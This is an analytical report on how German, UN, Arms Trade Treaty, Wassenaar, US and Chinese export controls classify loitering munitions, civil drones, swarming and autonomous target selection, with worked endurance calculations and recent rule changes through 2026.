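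The September 2025 decision on large drones makes little difference to loitering munitions, because most of them weigh much less in total than the 500 kg that a Category I system can carry.

### How Germany reads "other missiles"

The EU's military list applies to German companies when they export, but a second, national list applies from manufacture. The constitution forbids making, transporting or marketing weapons designed for warfare without the federal government's permission. The War Weapons Control Act of 1961 implements this rule through a War Weapons List of 62 items. A company that misclassifies a product, even through negligence, can face criminal penalties as soon as it has built it, according to *Investing in the German Defence Sector*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields.

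The list has no item for drones. An extract published by the trade fair organiser Messe Berlin, *Auszug aus der Kriegswaffenliste (KWKG)*, shows guided missiles at number 7, unguided rockets at number 8 and *sonstige Flugkörper*, which Freshfields translates as "other missiles", at number 9. *Flugkörper* literally means "flying body", so it can include machines that an English speaker would hesitate to call missiles.

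Official notes to the list, quoted by the research service of the German parliament (the Bundestag), already placed combat drones in number 9 and left reconnaissance drones out. The notes defined combat drones as drones with a destructive effect, but did not explain how to treat a half-finished weapon or a civil drone with new software.

In December 2025 the economics ministry published guidance on these cases. Noerr's *Loitering munitions and drones as war weapons* (2025), another law firm's summary, says that the ministry was responding to numerous enquiries. Its main rulings are:

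- **A complete loitering munition** is a war weapon if it has a warhead, a fuze, an engine and a way to seek its target. The type of explosive makes no difference, and a hand grenade will do.
- **An incomplete loitering munition** can be a war weapon without a warhead or fuze. It must be able to fly and have purpose-built functions to "track targets and dive onto them".
- **An armed drone that returns** is a war weapon whatever it carries. Overell (2026), in *Germany Issues New Guidance on Classifying Loitering Munitions and Armed Drones*, quotes the ministry as saying that a shotgun is in principle enough.
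- **An unarmed drone** counts if it is "objectively destined for armament", for example because it has a fire-control system connected to its flight electronics, or a bomb bay that could not reasonably carry cargo.
- **An interceptor drone** counts even if it has no warhead and destroys other drones by ramming them.
- **A reconnaissance drone** does not count, so long as it can only observe.

The ruling on incomplete munitions bears most directly on autonomy. The ministry reasons that a loitering munition does the same job as a guided missile with a seeker head, the part that detects the target and steers towards it. It therefore counts a camera and a program that together do this job as a seeker head, which is already on the list at number 58, even if the drone has no separate seeker. Noerr explains that when the hardware is ordinary and commercially available, only specific loitering software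 turns it into a war weapon. Of two drones with identical hardware, only the one with the tracking program would need the federal government's permission.

The ministry has come close to a behaviour test, but the behaviour it chose is tracking and diving. A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked on a screen fits that description as fully as one that found the vehicle without help. The ruling therefore separates weapons from cameras without distinguishing whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

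German law also classes armed drones that can land and fly again as "other missiles", although item 13 of the list covers combat aircraft. The US State Department, by contrast, argued in the INF dispute that a "missile" flies one way. The German ministry seems to have borrowed from item 13, which requires an integrated weapons system with target acquisition and fire control.

Lawyers have criticized parts of the guidance. Freshfields doubts the ruling on interceptors because the act covers only items intended for warfare, and police forces might want interceptors to protect power stations. Noerr questions the treatment of engines. The ministry counts an engine as a war weapon if it was designed for loitering munitions and is not also used in civil, dual-use or reconnaissance drones. But such engines are often simple products that were first used in civil drones.

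The guidance does not bind the courts, or the defence and finance ministries, which have their own responsibilities under the act. The economics ministry has announced a revision of the list itself. In the meantime, a company can ask the ministry to classify a product, much as an American exporter can ask the State Department, but the company will still need a separate export licence.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

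The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a reporting system and requires no licences. Since 1993 the General Assembly has asked every state to report its exports and imports of major weapons each year. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 175 states have reported at least once, and the Register captures an estimated 90% of the global arms trade by volume.

The Register has seven main categories, which expert groups from about 15 countries review roughly every three years. They have changed the aircraft categories twice to account for drones. The 2016 group recommended adding uncrewed combat aircraft to Category IV, until then the category for crewed combat aircraft (UN, 2016). The 2022 group recommended adding uncrewed combat helicopters to Category V (UNODA).

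Neither group's summary of its recommendations mentions loitering munitions. An exporter has to work from the definitions:

- **Category IV** includes uncrewed aircraft that engage targets "by employing" missiles, bombs, guns or other weapons. The phrase suits an aircraft that carries weapons better than one that is itself the weapon.
- **Category VII** covers missiles with a range of at least 25 km. It includes remotely piloted vehicles that have the characteristics of such missiles.

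A Harpy fits Category VII reasonably well because it flies hundreds of kilometres and carries a warhead into its target. Nobody pilots it remotely, so one could argue that the wording doesn't cover it, but it would be odd to exclude a munition for being more autonomous. A Switchblade 300's range of about 10 km is too short for Category VII. It belongs in Category IV only if an aircraft can "employ" a warhead by crashing.

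| | Harpy | Switchblade 300 | MQ-9 Reaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MTCR, by range and payload** | Category II | Outside the entries for complete systems | Category I |
| **Wassenaar munitions list** | ML4 or ML10 | ML4 or ML10 | ML10 |
| **US Munitions List** | Category IV or VIII | Category IV or VIII | Category VIII |
| **German War Weapons List** | Number 9 | Number 9 | Number 9 |
| **UN Register** | Probably Category VII | No clear category | Category IV |

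The German and UN entries in the table apply the published definitions to foreign weapons, and a government could classify those weapons differently. Even so, the table shows that although a small loitering munition needs a licence under the national lists, a state can export thousands without having to declare any to the UN as major weapons.

Armed uncrewed boats have the same problem. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counted 60 programmes for uncrewed maritime systems in 17 countries and more than 40 attacks between 2019 and 2024. Most of these systems fall outside the Register's categories because of their technical characteristics, so states do not report them. UNIDIR presented four options for closing the gap to the expert group that met in 2024 and 2025.

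Some governments oppose widening the Register's scope. According to a UN transcript, one delegate to the General Assembly's disarmament committee was sceptical of attempts to expand the Register and recalled that others had used it for purposes outside its scope, including to define arms embargoes. Resolution 2231, for example, used the Register's categories for its restrictions on conventional arms sales to Iran, so a state that agrees to a new reporting category may later find it in a sanctions resolution.

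Many states do not report. Submissions fell from 74 in 2023 to 65 in 2024, according to UNODA's yearbook. The office's participation tables for 2013 to 2022 show no reports from Iran, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, and none from any African state in two of those years. A new category for loitering munitions would reveal Iran's exports only if Iran began to report or its customers reported their purchases.

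### What the Arms Trade Treaty inherits

The Register's categories also affect binding law. The Arms Trade Treaty, which had 116 parties at the end of 2024, requires each party to assess the risks of an arms export before approving it and forbids some exports outright. Its list of weapons follows the Register's seven categories and adds small arms.

The treaty requires parties' national definitions to cover at least what the Register described when the treaty entered into force in December 2014. The Register added uncrewed combat aircraft two years later, so that change did not raise the treaty's minimum. Many parties' definitions cover more than the minimum.

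Control Arms, a coalition that campaigned for the treaty, raised the problem at a meeting of the parties in March 2026. Its *ATT Scope* (2026) warned that autonomous weapons and some uncrewed systems "may remain outside the Treaty's controls", depending on how each state interprets the categories. The coalition asked for a substantive discussion of the gaps.

The warning holds for small loitering munitions but not for autonomous weapons in general. The treaty still classifies an autonomous tank as a tank. A weapon falls outside the treaty because of its range or shape, regardless of its software.

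### Bode and Watts on human control

The most detailed public study of autonomy in these weapons is *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts 2023). It examines 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired, and covers their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The 24 include the Harpy, the Switchblade 300 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Details of each weapon are in a separate publication, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode 2023).

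Manufacturers advertise most of the 24 as weapons that keep a person in control. The operator watches through a data link, authorises the strike and can call it off. Bode and Watts therefore do not classify most loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, but they treat the Harpy as an exception. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two systems, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, is the clearest case of autonomous attack in the sample, and it recognises radar signals without machine learning.

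They nevertheless argue that these weapons have weakened human control. An operator who approves a target that software suggests may have little time or information to question it, so the approval can become nominal. The weapons also search larger areas for longer, which makes it harder to foresee where, when and against whom they will use force.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the uncertainty can grow. If a munition flies at speed *v* for time *t* and its sensor sees a distance *r* to each side, the largest area it can search is:

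**A = 2 × r × v × t**

A loitering munition that flies at 100 km/h with a sensor that sees 1 km to each side can search up to 100 km² in half an hour and up to 1,200 km² in six hours. The person who launches it may know what is in the smaller area but probably doesn't know what is in the larger one, and vehicles and people will move in and out of it before the attack. Endurance, which export lists measure for other reasons, therefore has some bearing on human control when a weapon selects its own targets.

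Bode and Watts recommend a binding treaty that would require a person to assess each attack directly, limit how long and how widely such weapons may search, and ban those that target people. They also want to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions. In a shorter article, they argue that these weapons have already set problematic precedents for human control (Bode and Watts 2023).

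The study's main limitation is its reliance on open sources. It acknowledges that gaps in the data fundamentally limit what can be known about the quality of human control. A company's brochure may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to impress a military, or stress the operator's role to reassure a foreign ministry. Even for the Harpy, the study notes, it remains unclear whether any military has used it in autonomous mode.

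Whether control has declined also depends on which weapons are compared. An artillery crew often cannot see where its shells land and cannot recall them. An operator with a live picture and an abort button has more control than that crew, although perhaps less than a pilot who steers a weapon to the target by hand. Bode and Watts make a good case that an operator's approval can become a formality, but we cannot tell from public sources how often it does.

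A later policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, similarly says that militaries usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, but that the weapons appear able to apply force without it. This is awkward for export officials, because approval may be a setting that the buyer can change after delivery.

### Evidence from the battlefield

The best-known report of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" against retreating troops a year earlier. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data connection to their operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had selected and struck anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer said an operator must approve an attack. The arms embargo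 on Libya covered arms of every type, so the panel did not need to decide whether the Kargu-2 was a missile or an aircraft.

There is more evidence from Ukraine, though much of it comes from companies and governments with a stake in it. It mostly concerns terminal guidance, the software that keeps a small attack drone aimed at a target its pilot has already marked. Both armies jam radio signals heavily, and a low-flying drone often loses its link just before impact, so the software helps when the pilot is most likely to lose control.

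Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Raising the success rate from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half. These figures depend heavily on the target and the jamming, but they explain why both sides want the software. Bondar also found that full autonomy was still a goal and that people still chose the targets.

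Some weapons reportedly go further. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia was using a new attack drone, the V2U, which could search for and select targets by itself. The service had examined the drone's computer, a commercially available module built around an Nvidia processor. Such an examination is good evidence of what the hardware could run but weaker evidence of how Russian crews used it, and Ukraine had reason to emphasise the threat.

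These drones also make controls on the finished munition less useful. A soldier near the front can attach a terminal guidance kit to a cheap airframe, and the kit can consist of a camera, a small computer and a program. Under the German guidance, the finished drone would be a war weapon because of that program. Under the Wassenaar munitions list, an exporter would need a licence for a kit specially designed for a military drone, but a general-purpose computer of the type found in the V2U would not meet that description.

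## Civil drones: from an autonomy test to an endurance test

Manufacturers design most drones for civil customers, so exporters look for them in the Wassenaar dual-use list rather than its munitions list. The entry is 9.A.12, which is 9A012 in the US and EU lists. Until December 2014, a drone could fall under this entry simply because it could fly itself. Since then, the test has been how long the drone can stay in the air.

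### The old test and its removal

The drone entry in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* (2012) covered drones with either of two abilities. The first was "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability", such as an autopilot with an inertial navigation system, which tracks the drone's position by measuring its movements. The second was controlled flight beyond the operator's direct visual range, for example by video link.

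Autonomy was therefore enough to bring a drone under the entry, but a drone could also qualify without it. A survey drone that followed waypoints in full view of its owner met the first condition, and one that a pilot steered over a hill by video met the second. The entry had no minimum range, payload or endurance. It exempted model aircraft but did not define them, so exporters had to decide whether a hobby drone with an autopilot was still a model.

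The entry also covered some parts, including equipment specially designed to control listed drones remotely, and navigation, guidance and control systems specially designed to go into them.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) shows no change to the drone entry that year. The *Summary of Changes* (2015) records that members approved a rewritten entry at their December 2014 plenary. The United States adopted the new text only in May 2015, which may explain why the Stimson Center's paper from that year still describes the old test.

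The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) gives two reasons for the rewrite. The first is that drone technology had made "substantial progress". The second is that officials found it very hard to tell remote-control components for small drones from those hobbyists use in model aircraft, and did not consider such components critical for large drones.

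Neither reason directly addresses the wording on autonomous flight. The most likely explanation is that autopilots had become common. Once a cheap drone can hold its position and follow a route by itself, that ability no longer distinguishes sensitive drones from the rest.

Wassenaar members kept an autonomy test for underwater vehicles. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* (2015), which contains the new drone entry, also covers untethered submersibles that can decide a course "without real-time human assistance". Radio and satellite signals barely penetrate seawater, so a submersible that navigates by itself needs equipment that a quadcopter does not. An autonomy test can still be useful where the ability is uncommon, but this one also covers navigation, not attack.

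### How the endurance test works

Under the 2014 text, a drone must be designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's "natural vision", which means unaided sight, with or without glasses. It must also meet one of two endurance conditions:

- at least 30 minutes but less than an hour, if it can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) or more
- an hour or more, whatever wind it can handle.

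Exporters calculate endurance at sea level, in a standard atmosphere with no wind.

The drafters made flight out of sight a requirement; it had been one of two alternatives. Autonomy now matters only if it helps a drone fly out of sight. The definition of "operator" includes anyone who "initiates or commands" the flight, so it covers a person who launches a self-flying drone and then does nothing. A drone that navigates itself for 90 minutes is therefore treated the same as one that a pilot steers throughout.

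The bureau's 2015 notice does not explain the choice of 30 minutes. The Commercial Drone Alliance and Consumer Technology Association (2026), two US industry groups, think officials were using flight time as a proxy for the MTCR's range test. If so, it was a poor proxy, because a drone flying at 60 km/h covers 30 km in half an hour, a tenth of the MTCR's 300 km. Flight time better indicates how long a drone can watch one place, which is useful to an army directing artillery even if the drone never goes far.

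The groups also objected to the gust condition. They argued that wind tolerance comes from ordinary motors and commercially available software, and that the rule discouraged engineers from building sturdy drones for bridge inspections or rescues in bad weather. They did not name a company that had weakened a product to avoid the rule, but the rule did create an incentive to do so, because among drones that could fly for 45 minutes, those less able to handle gusts were easier to export.

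### The spraying entry that still names autonomy

In the March 2024 edition of the MTCR annex, item 19.A.3 on spraying drones still contains the words that Wassenaar members deleted. It covers drones that can fly autonomously or under human control beyond direct vision, and that also have, or are designed or modified for, an aerosol system of more than 20 litres.

The autonomy wording has probably lasted because it has so little effect on which drones this entry controls. Almost any large farm drone meets the first part of the entry, so whether it is controlled depends on the size of its tank. The members wanted to control drones that could spread a chemical or biological agent, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether a pilot or an autopilot flies the drone.

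The US version of this entry is 9A120. In 2026 the United States made some of these drones easier to export without changing the test.

### The January 2026 rule

In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", directing the Commerce Department to speed up exports of civil drones to foreign partners. The bureau's first rule in response took effect on 20 January 2026. It kept every threshold in 9A012 but changed which destinations required a licence.

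Before the January rule, exporters could ship drones in the 30-to-60-minute endurance band without a licence only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The rule extended this to most Wassenaar states.

The rule also made long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization. This licence exception lets a company ship to a group of close US partners without an individual licence if it meets notification and reporting requirements. Drones that meet the MTCR's Category I test do not qualify.

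The bureau expected the changes to save 30 licence applications a year. In February, the industry groups cited that figure and asked the bureau to change the entry itself, with a three-hour endurance threshold and no gust condition.

### What the August 2026 rule relaxed

The bureau granted both requests in a final rule that took effect on 13 August. Drones that can fly out of sight for less than three hours stay in 9A012, but the rule removed the national security controls that had required most of the licences and left only anti-terrorism controls. According to WSGR, a US law firm, these allow exports to ordinary buyers everywhere except Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine. Drones that can fly for three hours or more still need a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

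Missile technology controls still apply to any drone with a range of at least 300 km. A drone that averages 100 km/h covers that distance in three hours, so a slower drone meets the three-hour endurance threshold first and a faster one meets the range threshold first. A manufacturer of fast drones therefore gains little from keeping endurance below three hours.

DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) summarises the bureau's reasoning. Most commercial drones can now fly for more than 30 minutes. Universities teach how to build one that flies for more than an hour, and open-source communities around the world share the same knowledge, so the old controls burdened US companies without keeping the technology from anyone.

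This is a good argument against a threshold of 30 or 60 minutes, but not a reason to choose three hours over two or four. The industry groups came closer to giving one when they wrote that some foreign drones could already fly for nearly three hours, though they did not name any. They also argued that endurance depends mainly on the battery, and that civil operators need long flights to inspect pipelines, railways and power lines.

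The 2015 rule put into US law a decision the Wassenaar members had made together. The 2026 rules carried out a presidential order and do not change the EU's version of 9A012. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) notes that the president imposed tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones and parts on the same day, and describes both measures as support for the domestic industry.

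### What the August rule tightened

The new entry has no minimum endurance. A drone that could fly out of sight for only 25 minutes used to fall outside 9A012, as did a 45-minute drone that couldn't handle strong gusts. The new entry covers both. Exporters still need no licence for most sales of these drones, but the bureau added the entry to its list of items subject to military end-user controls. WSGR advises companies to make extra checks on sales involving Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela, to confirm that no military will receive or use the drone.

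A drone carrying certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation systems stays under national security controls however briefly it can fly, according to *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026). The bureau was concerned that an adversary could buy a cheap drone, remove the sensor and discard the rest. Control of these drones therefore depends on their parts rather than their endurance, much as an accurate guidance set can raise a drone's category under the MTCR.

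The change most relevant to weapons concerns entry 9A610, which covers military aircraft that the US Munitions List does not describe. The bureau confirmed that 9A610 includes drones, and that even a civil design can fall under it. An exporter should review a drone under 9A610 if its maker added "at least one feature or capability", however minor, for a military customer that it would not also include for civil ones. Steptoe, another law firm, adds that the bureau gave reconnaissance, surveillance and combat support as examples of military uses, but did not say what else might count.

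The industry groups had asked for nearly the opposite in a related entry on military electronics. They complained that officials treated a drone as military after changes as small as a new user interface. They proposed exempting changes requested by a military if the result stayed within civilian capabilities and gave no decisive military advantage. The bureau's approach spares officials from judging how much a feature matters in combat, but it can catch trivial changes. The industry's approach would avoid catching trivial changes, but it could exempt an important military function once civil companies began to sell something similar.

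The bureau did soften the effect for parts and allies. It moved brackets, chargers, propellers and other minor parts for these drones to a less restrictive paragraph. It also allowed exports of some 9A610 drones to close partners under the Strategic Trade Authorization, but only for models it has approved.

### One quadcopter before and after August

A hypothetical quadcopter for inspecting roofs and power lines weighs 3 kg, including a 1 kg battery. Its pilot can fly it several kilometres away by video, and it remains stable in a 50 km/h gust. To classify it, the exporter needs its endurance, which is the battery's usable energy divided by the power the drone draws. For a drone that hovers, engineers estimate the power with this equation:

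**P = (m × g)^1.5 / (η × √(2 × ρ × A))**

Here m is the drone's mass, g is gravitational acceleration, η is the overall efficiency of the motors and rotors, ρ is air density and A is the total area swept by the rotors. With four rotors 40 cm across and an efficiency of 0.6, the quadcopter needs about 240 watts at sea level. If the battery provides 180 watt-hours, the drone can fly for 45 minutes.

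Until August, it met the condition for drones that fly for 30 to 60 minutes and can handle strong gusts. It is still in 9A012 because it can fly out of the operator's sight, but it no longer faces national security controls. The table shows what this means for buyers who are not on any restricted list.

| Buyer | Before 20 January 2026 | From 20 January | From 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company in Canada** | No licence | No licence | No licence |
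| **Company in Germany** | Licence or licence exception | No licence | No licence |
| **Company in Brazil** | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| **Civil company in China** | Licence | Licence | No licence, if checks find no military use |
| **Chinese military** | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The manufacturer then adds a target-recognition module, a small computer with a program that finds people and vehicles in the video and marks them on the pilot's screen. The module's 100 g weight and 15-watt power draw cut the drone's endurance to about 40 minutes. Judged by endurance alone, the drone would look slightly less sensitive than before.

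9A012 does not refer to what a drone can recognise. If the manufacturer developed the module for mountain rescue teams and sells it to anyone, the drone stays in the same paragraph and the table above does not change. If the module includes one of the listed thermal cameras, the drone needs a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom because of the camera, not the program.

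The result could also change if an army ordered the module. If the program distinguishes one model of tank from another, and no civil customer has a use for that, the manufacturer would have to review the drone under 9A610 and might have to classify it as a military aircraft. If an engineer connects the module to a weapon, the armed drone belongs on the US Munitions List. That list also covers swarming by certain military drones, but target recognition is a different function.

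The hardest case is a program that finds any person in an open field. A rescue team could use it to look for a lost walker, and an infantry unit could use the same code to look for soldiers. Because the feature has a civil market, it would not by itself trigger the bureau's guidance on military features. The classification depends on which users the manufacturer had in mind during development, but the buyer may use the program for a different purpose.

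### China's controls from November 2026

On 19 October 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a revision of its own drone controls, which took effect on 18 November. As Chen reported, the revision uses a three-hour endurance threshold, the same as the new US one. It also covers engines, autopilots and data links.

The Chinese and American rules differ more in how they treat parts. In 2014 the Wassenaar members stopped listing remote-control and guidance equipment under their drone entry, partly because they could not tell it from hobby equipment. China controls autopilots and links, even though it faces the same difficulty in telling them from hobby equipment.

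Control over parts gives China influence over drones that other countries assemble. DLA Piper reports that the US government found American manufacturers depend heavily on foreign suppliers for motors, speed controllers and batteries, and was particularly concerned about reliance on Chinese drone makers. A country that depends on foreign parts could be unable to get them even if its own rules allow it to build drones of any endurance.

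China's control on autopilots is also closer to the old Wassenaar autonomy test than anything in the current US entry for civil drones. But like that test, it covers how a drone flies, not how it chooses a target.

### Why the threshold has to keep moving

The bureau justified the three-hour threshold by what companies already sell, so it will go out of date as their products improve, and better batteries alone could make it outdated. The table compares the quadcopter with a winged drone of the same weight, because wings need much less power than rotors to keep a drone in the air. The figures for the winged drone are based on a cruising speed of 60 km/h, ten times as much lift as drag, and the same overall efficiency of 0.6.

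| 3 kg drone | Endurance with 180 usable watt-hours | Endurance with 270 usable watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Quadcopter** | 45 minutes | 68 minutes |
| **Winged drone** | 132 minutes | 198 minutes |

A battery that stored 50% more energy for the same weight would have taken the quadcopter past the old one-hour threshold. The same improvement would take the winged drone past the new three-hour threshold, but the drone's range would be about 200 km, so the missile controls would still not apply. The airframe and software would be unchanged in both cases.

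The quadcopter is unlikely to reach three hours soon. Extra batteries add weight, and they stop increasing a hovering drone's flight time once the batteries weigh twice as much as the rest of the drone. At that point, this quadcopter could fly for only about 64 minutes with the original type of battery. The three-hour threshold is therefore well above the flight times of battery-powered quadcopters, and is most likely to cause problems first for makers of small winged drones. Real drones also use energy to climb and run their electronics, so their flight times would be somewhat shorter.

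When ordinary products cross a control threshold, exporters need licences to sell what foreign competitors may sell without them. Exporters then ask for a higher threshold, and officials have little reason to refuse if they accept that the control no longer keeps the technology from anyone. The endurance threshold for national security controls rose from 30 minutes to three hours in less than 12 years.

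Over that time, refusing a licence became less likely to keep a buyer from getting a two-hour drone, although the drone's military value did not fall. A threshold based on foreign availability reflects how likely a refusal is to work, so a higher threshold does not mean that officials consider the drones harmless. One argument for still requiring licences for common items is that governments learn from applications who is buying. But each application takes up companies' and officials' time, and a buyer who wants to avoid attention can go to another country.

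The industry groups also objected that a drone's flight software is generally the same whether the battery lasts for 40 minutes or four hours. This objection applies to any list based on endurance, including the US list. The August rule removed national security controls from software for drones that fly for less than three hours but kept them on software specially designed for longer flights.

The civil market would also have affected an autonomy test, since autopilots became common before long flight times did. An autonomy test would have been harder to adjust, too. Officials can raise an endurance threshold from one hour to three and still control exports of the most capable drones. If the only test is whether a drone can navigate by itself, and nearly every drone can, they have to control almost all drones or drop the test. Officials would face the same choice with a future test for target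 recognition once rescue teams, farmers and security companies bought the software in large numbers, unless drafters could limit the test to a part of the function that civil users do not need.

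## Listing autonomous behaviour and AI software

A few entries on the US Munitions List describe what a machine does by itself rather than its range or payload. Two are in Category VIII, which covers aircraft, and a third has applied to underwater vehicles since 2025. The Commerce Department has also tried twice to list AI directly, once as a program and once as a trained model, but neither entry became permanent.

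### Flight control that responds to threats

Paragraph (h)(8) of Category VIII covers "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control systems". eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* defines these as systems that change an aircraft's controls or path, without input from the operator or pilot, to reduce the risk from "hostile threats". A system that detects an air defence radar and turns the aircraft behind a ridge before the crew reacts would qualify, whether the aircraft is a drone or a crewed fighter.

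The word "hostile" excludes most civil products. The collision-avoidance system on an airliner or a delivery drone also changes course without waiting for a person, but it steers away from other traffic, which is not hostile. Electronic warfare creates harder cases. Armies near several war zones jam satellite navigation, and civil aircraft fly through the affected areas. If an autopilot recognised the jamming and left the area by itself, its maker might need to ask the State Department for a ruling.

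The behaviour in (h)(8) is defensive. It helps an aircraft survive without a person's attention and does not affect who chooses what the aircraft attacks.

### Swarming and the 2016 request for an exclusion

Paragraph (h)(12) covers flight control and vehicle management systems that give drones a "swarming capability". In 2016 this meant the drones could interact with each other to avoid collisions and stay together or, if armed, to coordinate their targeting.

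When the State Department revised Category VIII in 2016, a commenter asked it to merge the swarming and threat-adaptive paragraphs into one that excluded commercial "sense-and-avoid" functions. The department refused, replying in the Federal Register's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) that avoiding collisions was only one part of the test. It said that the drones also had to "stay together", and that nobody had shown it a commercial flight control system that let several drones do both.

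In its reply, the department required industry to identify an existing product. It applied the same standard elsewhere in that rulemaking, where it kept its control on folding tail booms for helicopters because the commenter had not given an example of a current civil use. This standard is a reasonable way to avoid arguments about hypothetical products, but it keeps an entry in place until a civil product covered by that entry is already on the market. A company deciding whether to develop such a product therefore has to plan for the control.

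The department was probably right about commercial products in November 2016, though only narrowly. In a research project two years earlier, Gábor Vásárhelyi and colleagues in Hungary had flown ten quadcopters outdoors as a flock, with each drone steering by the positions it received from the others. Intel had recently flown 500 drones in formation without collisions at a light show in Germany, but they followed paths computed beforehand and did not respond to each other.

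The position lasted less than two years. Drone companies told the department that they were developing flight control systems for cooperative operations and feared that the entry would catch them. In the State Department's *Regulatory Reform Revisions to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2018), the department agreed that the text "could be more precise". It still considered swarming a military capability, but no longer thought that avoiding collisions, keeping formation and cooperating were enough to define it. The new wording, which took effect on 4 October 2018, requires drones that:

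- operate without human input
- interact to avoid collisions and fly in formations
- can adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment" or, if armed, coordinate targeting.

The version of the list in force in July 2026 has the same wording.

### Whether civil drones now swarm

Drone light shows have grown much larger since 2016, and Chinese companies have flown more than 10,000 drones at once from a single computer. The usual method has changed little. Each drone follows a stored path, and software checks before take-off that no two paths cross at the same moment, so even a very large show can run without the drones adapting to each other.

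Farm drones are different because they can work together without flying in formation, for example by dividing a field into strips. In 2024 the US aviation regulator allowed Hylio, a Texas manufacturer, to have one pilot fly three large crop sprayers at a time.

The most advanced examples come from research. *Swarm of Micro Flying Robots in the Wild* (2022), by Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University, describes ten palm-sized drones that flew through a bamboo forest. Each drone planned its own path on board and broadcast it to the others, and all of them replanned as trees came into view. The drones avoided collisions and could hold a formation, a combination that the State Department said in 2016 no commercial example had demonstrated.

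A company that sold the same system for searching forests after a storm would have to work out what the slash in "operational/threat environment" means. If it means "or", a tree in the swarm's path counts as a change in the operational environment, and the rescue swarm is a military item. If the phrase instead describes conditions in combat, the entry does not cover the swarm. The department wrote the 2018 text to release commercial cooperative drones from control, which favours the narrower meaning, but the wording allows either.

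| System | 2016 wording | Wording since October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Light-show drones on stored paths** | Outside | Outside |
| **Crop sprayers in separate strips** | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| **Search drones that replan around trees in formation** | Inside | Unclear |
| **Unarmed drones that reroute together around air defences** | Inside | Inside |
| **Armed drones that divide targets among themselves** | Inside | Inside |

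The 2016 reply therefore no longer describes the technology. Real-time adaptation is a better dividing line than staying together, but it is also the feature engineers most want in a civil swarm, so the 2018 wording is likely to have the same problem.

The phrase about coordinated targeting is the closest Category VIII comes to covering autonomy in attack, and it applies only to drones in a group. A single drone that finds and attacks a vehicle by itself is not swarming, but two drones that coordinate to avoid hitting the same vehicle arguably are, even if a person chose both vehicles.

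The drafting gives these paragraphs more reach than they seem to have. Neither paragraph contains the term "specially designed", so an exporter cannot use the exclusions in that term's definition to exempt a system that has the listed behaviour. And paragraph (a)(5) covers any drone specially designed to incorporate a defence article, which means an item on the Munitions List. If a manufacturer designs an unarmed drone around a listed swarm controller, the whole aircraft could become a Munitions List item. A swarm controller for a drone that can fly 300 km also counts as missile technology.

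### Entries that already describe automatic fire

Elsewhere on the list, the State Department has described automatic action against a target more plainly than it has for drones. eCFR gives three examples:

- **Firearms.** Category I covers firearms specially designed to integrate fire control, automatic tracking or automatic firing, and accessories specially designed for "automatic targeting".
- **Vehicle defences.** Category VII covers active protection systems, which detect and track an incoming threat and launch something to stop it.
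- **Mines.** Category IV defines a mine as a munition that explodes because of "the presence, proximity, or contact of a person or vehicle".

Nobody approves a mine's explosion at the moment it happens, and an active protection system has to react faster than a crew could. With a precision-guided rifle, by contrast, the shooter typically marks the target and the rifle fires once the aim is right. This is similar to a drone following a vehicle that its pilot has marked.

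These entries show that a government can list a behaviour fairly easily when the behaviour depends on special hardware and has no civil market. A mine, for example, has a fuze that an inspector can examine, and civilians do not buy mines. By contrast, target recognition on a drone needs only a camera, a processor and a program, all of which have many civil uses.

### Ground vehicles and underwater vehicles

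The State Department's export controls on ground vehicles do not depend on autonomy. Note 3 to Category VII applies the list's criteria whether a vehicle's control is "manual, remote, or autonomous" and whether it moves on wheels, tracks or legs, so an armed four-legged robot is assessed under the same criteria as other armed ground vehicles. When the department revised the note in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), it stressed that the scope of the controls had not changed.

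The practical advantage is that a software update cannot move a vehicle from one paragraph to another, but the drawback is that the classification does not prompt officials to find out what the vehicle does by itself. Category VII mentions autonomy once, in a paragraph on kits that convert a listed vehicle to run without a driver. A kit must include "remote or autonomous steering", together with acceleration, braking and a control system, so even that paragraph treats remote and autonomous control alike.

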